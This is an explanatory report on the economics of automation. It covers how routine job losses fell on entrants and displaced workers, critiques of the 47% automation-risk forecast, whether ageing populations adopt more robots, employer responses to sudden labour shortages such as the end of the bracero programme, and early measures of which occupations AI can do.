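The loss of middle-skill jobs does not necessarily mean that the people who held them lost their livelihoods, a common worry that the OECD describes. If an occupation's workers are spread evenly over a 40-year career, 2.5% of them retire each year, so it can shrink by 2.5% a year with no layoffs. The 16.9% fall in German manufacturing employment averaged less than 1% a year.

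People who would have joined the occupation then bear the loss. Dauth and colleagues found that most of the burden in Germany fell on young people entering the labour market, who started in services instead of manufacturing. Workers already in the plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often in new roles with better pay and less routine work. More young people in areas exposed to automation also went to university instead of vocational training, so some may be better off in the long run.

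In the United States, more of the people who did not get routine jobs ended up without work. *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2020) used survey data that followed people from month to month. It found that routine employment fell mainly because fewer people moved into it from unemployment or from outside the labour force, and less because more people left it. The drop in moves into routine work also accounts for a substantial part of the fall in US labour force participation.

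In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found that essentially all of the fall in American routine employment since the 1980s happened during downturns. Firms cut routine staff when sales dropped and did not hire them back when sales recovered. A country can therefore go through several years of growth with little sign of automation and then lose many routine jobs in a single year.

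Some displaced workers move to another job, often in low-paid services, and others stop working. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) found that some Americans who left employment after robots arrived went on to receive disability benefits, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026).

### Who bore the wage losses

Robots had almost no effect on average earnings among German manufacturing workers, but workers whose employers kept them on earned more, while those who had to change plant or leave manufacturing lost a significant amount and did not easily recover. Workers with and without a degree fared much the same, so the losses depended more on whether the employer found them a new role than on education.

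In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compared groups of American workers by sex, education, age and background. They attribute 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to the falling relative pay of groups that did routine work in industries that automated quickly.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, argues that these workers had trouble moving to better-paid occupations because automation affects similar occupations at the same time. A welder's skills carry over to assembly or machine operation, but robots and software have reduced demand for those workers too. Jobs in nursing or sales are still available, but a welder's skills are worth much less in them.

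Fan mapped occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need, and used the language model GPT-4o to classify which of 19,200 tasks machines could do. When Fan assumed that workers could move between any two occupations equally easily, a 1% rise in an occupation's relative wage drew in about 3% more workers. When Fan instead assumed that workers move more easily between occupations with similar skills, the response between occupations with different skills fell to about 1.1%.

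Fan estimates that automation opened a relative wage gap of up to 50% between the most and least exposed occupations. Workers recovered only about 20% of their losses by changing occupation in a long-run calculation, and about half in a version that tracked automation's gradual spread. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on the model and on GPT-4o's judgement of what machines could do decades ago, which is a rough guide. In both versions, most workers stayed employed in or near their old occupation but earned less than people elsewhere, which fits the finding that robots had a small effect on total employment.

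### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which became the best-known forecast of job losses from automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. A statistical program used those judgements, and data on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each occupation needs, to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

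The figure was an estimate of what would become technically possible to automate, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would disappear, since that depends on wages, regulation and what new work appears, but many news reports presented the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected to treating whole occupations as automatable. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, although only part of a bookkeeper's work is routine. Using a survey of workers' own reports of what they did, Arntz and colleagues found that only 9% of American jobs had a risk above 70%. That estimate may be too low, because people may overstate how varied their work is, and an employer can reorganise a job so that a machine takes the routine part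 and fewer people do the rest.

American employment rose 12%, from 143.9 million in 2013 to 161.3 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The population aged 16 and over grew by about 9% in that time. In September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that the widespread job losses people had feared from the AI tools of the 2010s had not happened. They also pointed out that measures of what machines could do leave out the costs and laws that determine how quickly firms adopt them.

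Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk was more accurate than their headline number. In *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) found that employment across 21 countries grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. They used a later set of risk estimates based on the same approach. Some of the occupations near the top of Frey and Osborne's own list shrank. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% probability of automation, and Deming, Ong and Summers found that American employment in retail sales fell by 25% in about a decade, probably because shopping moved online. Ordering from warehouses reduced the need for shop salespeople without requiring machines that could do their job.

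## Do countries with slower-growing or ageing populations automate more?

Countries with ageing populations have bought more industrial robots than younger countries, and ageing itself is probably part of the reason. The evidence that slower population growth has the same effect is weaker, and studies of artificial intelligence have produced conflicting results.

The answer affects how many new jobs a country needs. The calculation of that number adds the rate at which automation removes jobs to the rate of population growth, as if neither affected the other. If firms automate more where workers are scarce, a country with a shrinking workforce also loses jobs faster, so its need for new jobs is closer to that of a growing country than the calculation suggests.

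### An old idea about scarce workers

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when labour becomes more expensive relative to machinery, people have more reason to invent ways of using less labour. Nguyen (2026) recounts in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* that in 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk linked the faster mechanisation of American industry in the nineteenth century, compared with Britain's, to higher American wages.

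Comparing wages across countries cannot show whether scarce labour leads to automation, because wages are also high where workers are productive, and good machines make workers productive. Population data provide a better test, because the number of 40-year-olds in a country depends mostly on how many babies were born there 40 years ago, and those births were not a response to current automation.

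### Sharing savings among more workers

In *Population Growth and Automation Density* (2021), Abeliansky and Prettner set out a model with two kinds of capital. Ordinary capital (K) means the buildings and machines that workers use. Automation capital (P) means machines, such as robots, that take a worker's place, and one unit of it does the work of one person. L is the number of workers, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. Output is:

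Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1 − α)

A robot earns its owner what the worker it replaces would have earned, so the return on automation capital equals the wage. Savers hold both kinds of capital only if both pay the same return. Setting the two returns equal gives the amount of automation capital per worker:

P/L = ((1 − α)/α) × K/L − 1

If α is one third, this becomes 2 × K/L − 1. A country with one unit of ordinary capital per worker then has one unit of automation capital per worker. If ordinary capital per worker falls by 10%, to 0.9, automation capital per worker falls by 20%, to 0.8. The table gives more cases.

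| Total capital per worker | Ordinary capital per worker | Automation capital per worker | Wage (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 84 |

Faster population growth moves a country down the table because one generation's savings become the next generation's capital, and more workers have to share it. Suppose a country with a constant population would have 2.0 units of capital per worker. If its population instead grows by 0.8% a year for 20 years, it has about 17% more workers, and the same savings provide only 1.7 units each. Mali and Niger would be near the bottom of the table. Abeliansky and Prettner give them as examples of countries where workers are so plentiful and wages so low that robots are a poor investment.

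As the wage column shows, a country in the model with any automation capital has the same wage however fast its population grows. Slower population growth leads to more robots because savers have more wealth per worker to invest. They put two thirds of the extra into robots, because more ordinary machines would lack people to run them. This differs from Hicks's idea, in which firms automate because labour has become more expensive.

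Robots cannot replace every worker, so Abeliansky and Prettner also solved a version of their model in which robots fully replace only low-skilled workers. In this version, raising population growth from 0.9% to 1.0% a year lowers automation capital per worker by about 2% a generation later. The faster growth also makes the workforce 2% larger over 20 years, so most of the fall comes from dividing the machines among more people. The model assumes that a country invests only its own savings, but a fast-growing country that can borrow abroad need not run short of capital.

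### The test on 60 countries

Abeliansky and Prettner then compared how fast the number of industrial robots per thousand inhabitants grew in 60 countries between 1993 and 2013. Averaging the data over three-year periods left five observations for each country. When population growth rose by 1%, the growth rate of robot density was about 2% lower. The journal version, *Automation and population growth* (2023), reports the same result.

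These figures are percentages of the growth rates, not percentage points. A 1% rise in population growth means going from 1% a year to 1.01%, and a 2% reduction in robot density growth of 10% a year lowers it to 9.8%. These conversions are approximate, because Abeliansky and Prettner added a constant to both growth rates before taking logarithms, to deal with zeros and negative numbers. In the transformed data, population growth one standard deviation higher is associated with growth in robot density about half a standard deviation lower, which is a sizeable link.

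A small part of the link is arithmetic, since a larger population means fewer robots per person for a given number of robots. If a country's robots increase by 33% over three years and its population by 3%, robot density grows by 29.1%. If the population grows by 4% instead, density grows by 27.9%. Population growth is then a third faster, but density growth is only about 4% slower. For the effect to be as large as Abeliansky and Prettner estimate, firms would also have to buy fewer robots.

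The estimate depends heavily on the comparison used. Pooling all countries and periods gives a coefficient of −0.54, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing each country with itself over time gives −2.03, but this shrinks to −1.44 and is only weakly significant after controlling for income per person.

Comparing each country with itself over time is the better method because it removes permanent differences between countries. But it relies on changes in population growth from one three-year period to the next, which are a poor measure of how scarce workers are. Fewer births slow population growth long before they shrink the workforce, whereas the model treats the two as the same. Migration changes the workforce quickly, but migrants tend to go to booming countries, where firms are probably also buying more robots, and this could hide part of the effect of slower population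 growth.

### A shortage of middle-aged workers

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation depends on which workers are scarce. In their model, middle-aged workers do production tasks, which need strength and dexterity, and older workers do service and support tasks. Machines can take over only production tasks.

Ageing leaves fewer middle-aged workers, who tend to do production work, relative to older workers, who tend to do service work. Production wages therefore rise and service wages fall. More production tasks then become cheaper to do by machine, so firms automate them. Inventors also earn more from new machines, so they develop more. The response should be strongest in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and in those whose tasks are easiest to automate.

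In this model, automation cannot push the production wage below its starting point, because firms and inventors are responding to the higher wage. But countries that import robots designed elsewhere may not be short of workers, and cheaper robots can then lower pay. Germany and Japan built over 80% of the roughly 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017, so ageing in a few countries may affect workers in many others.

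American data support the assumption that middle-aged workers are more likely than older ones to do blue-collar work. The ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers drops sharply from about age 50. Robots reduced employment and wages in American towns mainly for people aged 35 to 54. The losses were mild for those just above 55, and those over 65 were unaffected.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used "middle-aged" for people aged 36 to 55 in the 2018 version of the paper, but for everybody aged 21 to 55 in the published version. They measure ageing as the number of people aged 56 and over divided by the number aged 21 to 55.

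### How much difference ageing made

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, leaving out Japan and Russia because the definition used for their robot counts had changed. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-ageing half of the countries and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

Older countries are also richer, so Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for income, schooling, population, region and each country's age structure at the start. With these controls, a 10-point rise in the ageing ratio, for example from 0.45 to 0.55, was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. On this estimate, Germany's faster ageing accounts for half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. The share is about 80% when countries with more manufacturing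 are given more weight.

Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of close to half, but that probably includes differences between world regions, so 35% is the better figure for ageing.

Robots could also change a country's age structure, since young people move to where the jobs are. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as an instrument, meaning that they predicted each country's ageing from those rates and used only the predicted part. The estimated effect of ageing was slightly larger than before. Among the 31 OECD countries, these birth rates predict ageing less reliably, which can distort the result. A simpler instrument, the fall in birth rates between 1960 and 1980, predicts their ageing well and also gives a significant effect.

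The timing is also consistent with ageing encouraging automation. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict a country's robot purchases after 1993, but the ageing that forecasters expected between 2015 and 2025 predicts them about as well as the ageing that happened between 1990 and 2015. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has good reason to consider how many workers will be available in the future.

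Ageing countries also invent more automation. A 20-point difference in ageing, about the gap between Germany and the United States, is associated with a 24% larger share of robotics in a country's American patents and roughly double the share of robots in its exports of machinery and other inputs. The patent result is less secure because it loses statistical significance in the full sample once Acemoglu and Restrepo also control for the size of manufacturing and the total number of patents.

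### Productivity, pay and missing workers

Ageing could raise productivity through automation, or lower it because workers in their forties tend to earn the most and presumably produce the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear overall effect across industries in 24 countries between 1995 and 2007. A 10-point rise in the ageing ratio went with 1.9% lower output per worker, but the margin of error is much larger than the estimate. The pattern between industries is clearer, with output per worker rising by 16% more in an industry that robots suit well, such as metal products, than in one that they suit badly, such as agriculture.

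The same 10-point increase in ageing was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the labour share. Output per worker did not clearly rise to offset this, so pay in these industries probably grew more slowly where the population was ageing faster. Slower pay growth is compatible with a shortage of production workers, whose relative wages rose, because the model predicts lower wages for older workers.

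The extra robots replace only a small part of the workers that ageing removes. If 690 of every 1,000 adults are aged 21 to 55, the ratio of older adults to this group is 0.45. If the ratio rises to 0.55 and the number of adults stays the same, the group shrinks to 645, a fall of 6.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate implies that this rise would add about 2.5 robots per thousand industrial workers over the 35 years for which they measure ageing. Even at the American estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that is about 8 jobs per thousand, or 0.8%. Ageing also encourages firms to buy other kinds of machine, so the total number of jobs replaced is higher, but it would have to be about eight times the robot figure to match the loss of workers.

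### Population growth or age structure?

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested Abeliansky and Prettner's explanation. Countries where the number of people aged 21 to 55 grew faster adopted fewer robots, and countries where the number of older people grew faster adopted more, by a similar amount. Once they allowed for ageing, the change in total population had no relationship with robot adoption. They conclude that robot adoption depends on the age composition of the workforce, not its size.

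The two explanations are related, because slow population growth eventually produces an older population. Suppose everybody lives to 80 and nobody migrates. A country ends up with about 51 people aged 56 and over for every 100 aged 21 to 55 if births grow by 1% a year, and about 69 if births are constant. A country whose growth slows from 1% to zero therefore ages by about 18 points on Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, but this takes decades.

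When people live longer, the population grows faster and also becomes older. Abeliansky and Prettner's model predicts less automation in that case, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's predicts more. The two models also differ on when a fall in births affects automation. In the first, slower population growth affects it immediately, while in the second, firms respond when they foresee a shortage of working adults.

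Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Abeliansky and Prettner study the percentage growth of robot density, so an increase from 0.01 to 0.02 robots per thousand people counts as 100% growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo study the number of robots added, which in this example is very small. Population growth could matter for countries buying their first robots, and age structure could matter for those buying thousands.

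When Abeliansky and Prettner controlled for the dependency ratio, their estimate barely changed but became less precise. That ratio counts children as well as people over 64, so controlling for it does not test whether a shortage of middle-aged workers explains their result.

The evidence is stronger for ageing than for slow population growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result on ageing holds when past births are the source of variation, has the right timing, and is strongest in the industries where their model predicts it. Using separate data on firms in 139 countries, Nguyen found that ageing had a significant positive effect on whether firms adopted automation. The growth rate of the population aged 15 to 64 had no significant effect, and its estimate had the opposite sign to the one expected.

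### Other explanations for the link

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that faster-ageing countries installed more robots even within the same industry. They compared within industries since the link might otherwise reflect what ageing countries make. Germany and South Korea, for example, have large car industries, and car-makers use more robots than any other industry. The result also holds when they reduce the influence of South Korea, which was ageing fastest and adding the most robots. When they allow for each country's own trend and compare periods of faster and slower ageing within each country, most estimates remain significant, though some only weakly.

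Sixty countries is still a small sample, and countries differ in too many ways for 60 observations to separate. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at 722 local areas of the United States. They had no count of robots there, so they recorded whether an area had any integrators, the firms that install and program robots. Ten points more ageing raised the chance of having one by 6.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20%. That figure depends heavily on the birth-rate instrument, without which the estimate is about 1.5 points. Migration may explain the difference, since Americans move between towns far more than people move between countries.

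Industrial robots are also a narrow measure of automation. Even in manufacturing, only about 8% of German plants used robots in 2018, and a small number of plants owned most of them, according to a survey of nearly 16,000 workplaces reported in IFR's *Who is Using Robots in Germany?* A country's robot count therefore reflects the decisions of relatively few large factories.

Acemoglu and Restrepo partly answer this by showing that ageing countries also import more automatic welding machines, weaving machines and computer-controlled machine tools. They found no such link for computers, vending machines or laundry machines, which supports their explanation because these machines do not replace middle-aged production workers. Their evidence therefore does not cover office software.

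### Schooling and women's work

Education could explain part of the link, or be one of the ways low birth rates lead to automation. Abeliansky and Prettner note that parents with fewer children spend more on educating each one, and people with more education are less likely to take factory jobs. Low birth rates would then reduce the supply of production workers both by lowering the number of young people and by sending a larger share of them to university.

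When Acemoglu and Restrepo control for rising schooling and changes in women's labour force participation, the effect of ageing falls by about a tenth and remains significant. Low birth rates may lead to more schooling, so these controls probably remove some of ageing's true effect. Rising schooling is associated with more robots in OECD countries, but not clearly in the full sample. Within the OECD, rising schooling explains 17% of the variation that other factors leave unexplained, and ageing explains 39%.

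Women are also less likely than men to do factory work, so the same reasoning predicts more robots where more women join the labour force. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no consistent link, which they call potentially puzzling and which counts somewhat against their mechanism. However, women's participation was already high in many of these countries and changed less than the age structure. It may also rise because services are expanding and factories are shrinking, which would reduce demand for robots at the same time.

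### Does ageing speed up the adoption of AI?

Nguyen used World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. Managers described recent changes to their production process in their own words, and a language model picked out the answers that mentioned AI, automation or robots. Only 1,656 firms, or 1.9%, had adopted any of these. In a country with 10 more people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64, a firm was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted one of them, which is roughly a third of the average rate.

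Most of these firms had adopted automation or robots. Only 221 explicitly mentioned AI, and for them the link with ageing is positive but weakly significant. The overall link is strongest among firms with 100 or more workers, which can spread the cost of a machine over more output. It disappears when Nguyen weights the firms to represent each country's economy, which gives small firms more influence. It is also not significant among the 27 advanced economies, whose age structures differ less.

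Nguyen's other results suggest that the comparison between countries reflects more than ageing. Among countries with the same income per person, 10 points more ageing is also associated with over 40% higher output per worker and about 40% higher wages in the surveyed firms. Ageing can hardly cause differences that large, so older countries must differ from younger ones in ways that Nguyen's controls miss, and some of those differences may also lead firms to automate. Nguyen found a slightly larger effect when using ageing predicted from each country's age structure in 2000, but acknowledges that this does not solve the problem if that age structure already reflected long-standing differences in education or institutions.

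Within Europe, an older workforce seems to reduce AI adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 European Union countries between 2021 and 2025. Firms adopted AI less in industries with many workers under 25 or many aged 50 or older. Adoption was highest where most workers were between 25 and 49. The researchers suggest that workers in this age group have more experience and less fear that machines will take over their tasks. The pattern is weaker in industries more exposed to AI.

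Cette and colleagues measure the age of an industry's workers, while Nguyen measures the age of a country's whole population, so both could be right. A general shortage of workers gives firms a reason to adopt new technology, but an older staff may make adopting it harder. Neither study finds that ageing speeds up AI adoption in rich countries, which have aged the most.

AI also does different work from robots, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model ageing encourages firms to automate only the tasks done by the workers who are scarce. André and Schief find in an OECD working paper, based on a survey of adult skills, that younger workers are more exposed to automation by AI. An ageing country has fewer young people, so its firms have a reason to give AI the tasks that new recruits would have done, such as first drafts and simple analysis. AI is less able to do the work of retiring older people,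 so firms may still struggle to replace them.

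## What do employers do when workers suddenly become scarce or plentiful?

Employers who lose workers can raise pay, buy machines, switch to products that need fewer workers, or produce less. It is easier to tell which they choose when a law or disaster suddenly removes workers from some places but not from similar ones. The link that Acemoglu and Restrepo found between ageing and robots is less clear evidence of this choice, because countries age slowly and differ in many other ways.

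In theory, a shortage of workers can either encourage or discourage new technology. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, describes both cases. A tomato harvester lets a farm gather the same crop with fewer people, so the machine is worth more when workers are scarce. A better fertiliser raises what each worker produces, so it is worth more when there are many workers.

### The end of the bracero programme

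From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a few weeks or months at a time. At its height the programme supplied farms with almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. These changes were mainly meant to raise pay and create jobs for American farm workers, and they seemed certain to work. A sociologist had told Congress that, by extending the programme, it had "passed a law which repeals the law of supply and demand".

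In 1966 the Secretary of Labor announced that ending the bracero programme had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. His evidence was that farm employment of Americans had risen in three states, but he did not check whether it had also risen in places that had no braceros. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) makes that comparison, using government archives to work out how many braceros each state had employed. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers in 1955. In an earlier version of the paper, Clemens and colleagues estimated that highly exposed states lost roughly a third of their hired seasonal labour.

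In a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, farm wages were predicted to rise by about 12% if farmers changed nothing, and by about 3% if farmers only adjusted how much of their usual equipment they used. The data rule out both predictions. Wages rose at similar rates in states that had employed many braceros and states that had employed few, and faster in states that had employed none. The number of Americans doing seasonal farm work did not rise either.

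### Why pay can stay the same

Suppose there are 100 fields, and farmers can harvest each one with 10 pickers, or with 5 pickers and a machine that rents for $500 a week. At a wage of $100 a week, both methods cost $1,000. If there are 800 pickers, farmers harvest 60 fields by hand and 40 by machine. If 200 pickers then leave, farmers who are short of workers offer higher wages. This makes the machine cheaper, so they switch 40 fields to machines. They now harvest 20 fields by hand and 80 by machine, which employs the 600 remaining pickers, and the wage returns to $100.

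If 200 pickers arrive, the reverse happens. Farmers send back the machines, harvest every field by hand and employ all 1,000 people at $100. The wage changes only when farmers can no longer switch between machines and workers. With fewer than 500 pickers, every field already has a machine, so farmers compete for workers and the wage rises. With more than 1,000, no machines are left to replace, so the wage falls.

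According to Clemens and colleagues, few Californian tomato growers were using harvesting machines in 1964, although the machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the harvest per worker. Growers adopted them very quickly once the braceros had gone. Ohio growers, who were unaffected by the loss of the braceros, showed no such shift. Cotton and sugar beet growers also seem to have mechanised, although the evidence for those crops is weaker.

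Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus fruit and melons had no comparable machine to buy. Some tomato growers had the same problem, because the harvester was unsuitable for delicate tomatoes sold fresh. Clemens and colleagues tracked nine major crops in the exposed states. Output of tomatoes and cotton dipped only briefly, but output of five of the six crops that farmers could not readily mechanise fell sharply and stayed low. A shortage can raise pay in such crops, but in the model pay rises only until growers find it more profitable to plant something else, leave the land fallow or sell it for another use.

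These results would be misleading if Mexicans without papers had replaced the braceros. Officials recorded that over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests did not rise much in the following years. Counts of all hired farm workers, which include unauthorised ones, are consistent with a loss of one worker for each bracero who left, but those counts are missing for 11 of 46 states. The number of American farm workers was already changing differently in states with and without braceros before 1964, which also weakens the employment comparison. The result is the same when the comparison covers only states that had employed braceros.

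Farm jobs therefore disappeared along with the workers, even though the growers still had their customers, because growers changed their methods or their crops.

### New inventions as well as new purchases

Tomato growers bought a machine that already existed. To see whether the shortage also led to new inventions, San looked for the names of 16 crops in American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment from 1948 to 1985. In 1964, the share of seasonal labour supplied by foreign workers had ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce.

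Until 1965, patenting followed similar trends for crops that used many foreign workers and crops that used few. After that, each additional percentage point of foreign labour was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year. A crop whose share of foreign workers had been 16 points higher (one standard deviation) gained about 70%, or almost three patents a year on top of an earlier average of four. The increase began almost at once, so inventors probably had some designs nearly ready, but it lasted for at least 15 years.

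The increase in patents was largest for the work that needed the most people. Harvesting took about half of all labour hours, and one percentage point more foreign labour went with 3.1% more harvesting patents. Cultivation took about a quarter of the hours, and the figure was 0.9%. There was no clear effect for working the soil. Sixteen crops is a small sample, and San notes that new technology may save more labour in farming than in other industries. A patent also does not mean that a machine worked well enough for farmers to buy it.

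Landowners lost because farmland values fell in the counties most exposed to the end of the programme and did not recover, despite the new machines. American farm workers had not gained either, so neither group that the policy directly affected benefited. San did not estimate whether other people gained, for example through cheaper food in later years.

### After the Mississippi flood

In 1927 the levees along the lower Mississippi broke in 145 places, and the river flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross put almost half of the Black residents of the flooded parts of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas into camps, which white planters largely controlled. In many camps guards forced people to work and beat those who tried to leave. Many families then left for Chicago and other northern cities.

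*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared 163 counties in four states according to how much of their land had flooded. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in a completely flooded county relative to one that stayed dry, and it was still lower in 1950. The value of farm machinery was about the same in both kinds of county in 1930. By 1940 it had grown 46% to 81% more in the flooded ones, depending on which other differences between counties the paper controlled for. Average farm size also grew more in the flooded counties over the following decades.

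Planters took about ten years to do this, whereas the tomato growers acted almost immediately. One reason may be that a tractor could prepare and cultivate a cotton field but not pick the cotton. A planter who needed many hands for the harvest often hired them for the whole year, so he gained little from saving their labour in spring. Farms grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical cotton pickers were spreading. A machine that does one part of the work may therefore be of little use to an employer who still needs the same people for the rest.

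The flood destroyed equipment as well as driving people away, but planters replacing old tools with newer ones probably doesn't explain the gap between the counties. Tractors lost about 12% of their value a year, so most of what planters bought in 1927 would have worn out by 1935, yet the gap kept growing. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar change in counties near other large southern rivers that had not flooded.

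The flood provides less evidence about pay, because there are no wage figures by county. The value of crops per person rose, which is consistent with higher labour costs but doesn't prove them. The total population of the flooded counties also hardly changed, since white residents replaced Black ones. Planters had lost cheap workers whom they had kept in place partly through threats and violence, so the flood is better evidence of how employers respond when cheap labour becomes expensive than when there are fewer people. Planters had tried hard to prevent the departures, and land values did not jump afterwards, so they probably did not expect to profit from mechanising.

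### When workers are plentiful

If a shortage of workers encourages automation, an influx should discourage it. In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, Lewis (2011) studied American cities in the 1980s and 1990s. Immigrants tend to settle near earlier immigrants, so some cities gained many more low-skilled workers than others for reasons largely unrelated to their factories' plans. Metal and equipment plants in the cities that gained more installed significantly less automated machinery per unit of output.

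Plants in both groups of cities had started with similar plans to automate, which makes it less likely that immigrants simply went to places with old-fashioned factories. Lewis's earlier working paper, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, also found the difference between plants in the same narrow industry. The machines replaced the least-skilled workers and made middle-skilled workers more useful. Lewis infers from how plants used their machines that immigration lowers the relative pay of low-skilled workers by less than it would if factories used the same machinery everywhere. The result covers only two groups of industries.

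Germany provides a better test, because officials decided where the newcomers would live. About 2.5 million people of German descent moved there from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006. At first they could settle where they liked, and many chose regions with a lot of factory work. From 1996, most West German states assigned new arrivals to places according to quotas based mainly on population, area and tax revenue. Anyone who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits.

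*Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) compares patents in 127 West German regions, using a program to identify automation patents by their wording. Where the arrivals increased the low-skilled workforce by 10%, automation's share of the region's patents fell by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. That is about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The number of other patents hardly changed.

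The fall was concentrated in large manufacturers, in patents for production methods, and in regions where workers had been scarce. This suggests that manufacturers dropped projects meant to save labour in their own plants. The fall was largest in the fourth year and then faded, perhaps because fewer people were arriving each year. Danzer and colleagues measured inventions, not the machines factories installed, and factories can also buy machines invented in other regions.

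Plentiful labour does not always discourage machinery. Doran and Yoon, cited by Danzer and colleagues, found that low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century increased invention overall. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada found in *People and Machines* (2019) that before about 1890 machines in American factories worked better alongside low-skilled workers than skilled ones, so being able to hire more low-skilled workers gave factory owners a reason to buy more machines. Around 1890 machines began to work better alongside skilled workers. Factories could then absorb many less-skilled immigrants by using less machinery per worker, with only a modest fall in those workers' relative pay.

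### How far the findings on pay apply

Only the bracero and German studies measured wages directly. In Germany, the arrivals had no systematic effect on pay, but this may have little to do with firms switching away from machines. Collective agreements covered over 80% of German workers in 1990 and 68% in 2000, so employers could not easily cut pay. Low-skilled employment grew in the regions that received more people, and so did unemployment.

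The evidence that pay need not rise when workers leave comes mainly from the end of the bracero programme. The braceros worked in one industry, farming, which could buy machines at a price set largely by the rest of the economy. If a whole country loses workers, employers in many industries will want machines at once, so pay could rise for some years until the supply of machines catches up. But employers can see population ageing coming decades ahead, while the growers had less than three years between the first restrictions and the end of the programme.

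All of these episodes are also old, and they involve farms and factories. They cannot show whether the fall in US immigration in 2025 has led farms, builders or care providers to automate, and they are an especially poor guide to building and care. They do suggest that the first thing to check is whether a suitable machine is already on sale. If one is, employers may adopt it within a year or two, with little change in pay. If not, a builder or care provider may respond as the strawberry growers did in 1965, by paying the remaining workers somewhat more and taking on less work.

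## Is AI reducing employment in the occupations it can do?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could draft letters, summarise documents and write computer code. Since then, total employment in the occupations AI is best suited to has kept growing in the American firms whose payrolls economists have studied. But the number of workers in their early twenties in those occupations has fallen, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

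### What AI reaches that earlier machines did not

Earlier machines needed explicit rules, but a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text, so it can summarise a contract or soften the tone of a letter. It can now do most work with words, numbers or code, but not a lot of physical work.

Many of the affected jobs are well paid. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

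The best models of late 2026 are often, but not reliably, as good as experts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

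### Measuring exposure

Most studies use scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its task scores. An occupation with four tasks scored 1, four scored 0.5 and two scored 0 has an exposure of about 0.6.

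Those scores describe what AI could do. The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people use it for by calculating the share of conversations with the chatbot Claude that concern each task. It also separates conversations in which users hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude.

A job that is highly exposed to AI may not disappear. Suppose analysts spend 60% of their week on tasks that AI does in half the time. The same work then takes 30% fewer hours, so a firm could do it with 30% fewer analysts. But analysis also becomes cheaper, and if clients order 43% more of it, the firm needs as many analysts as before.

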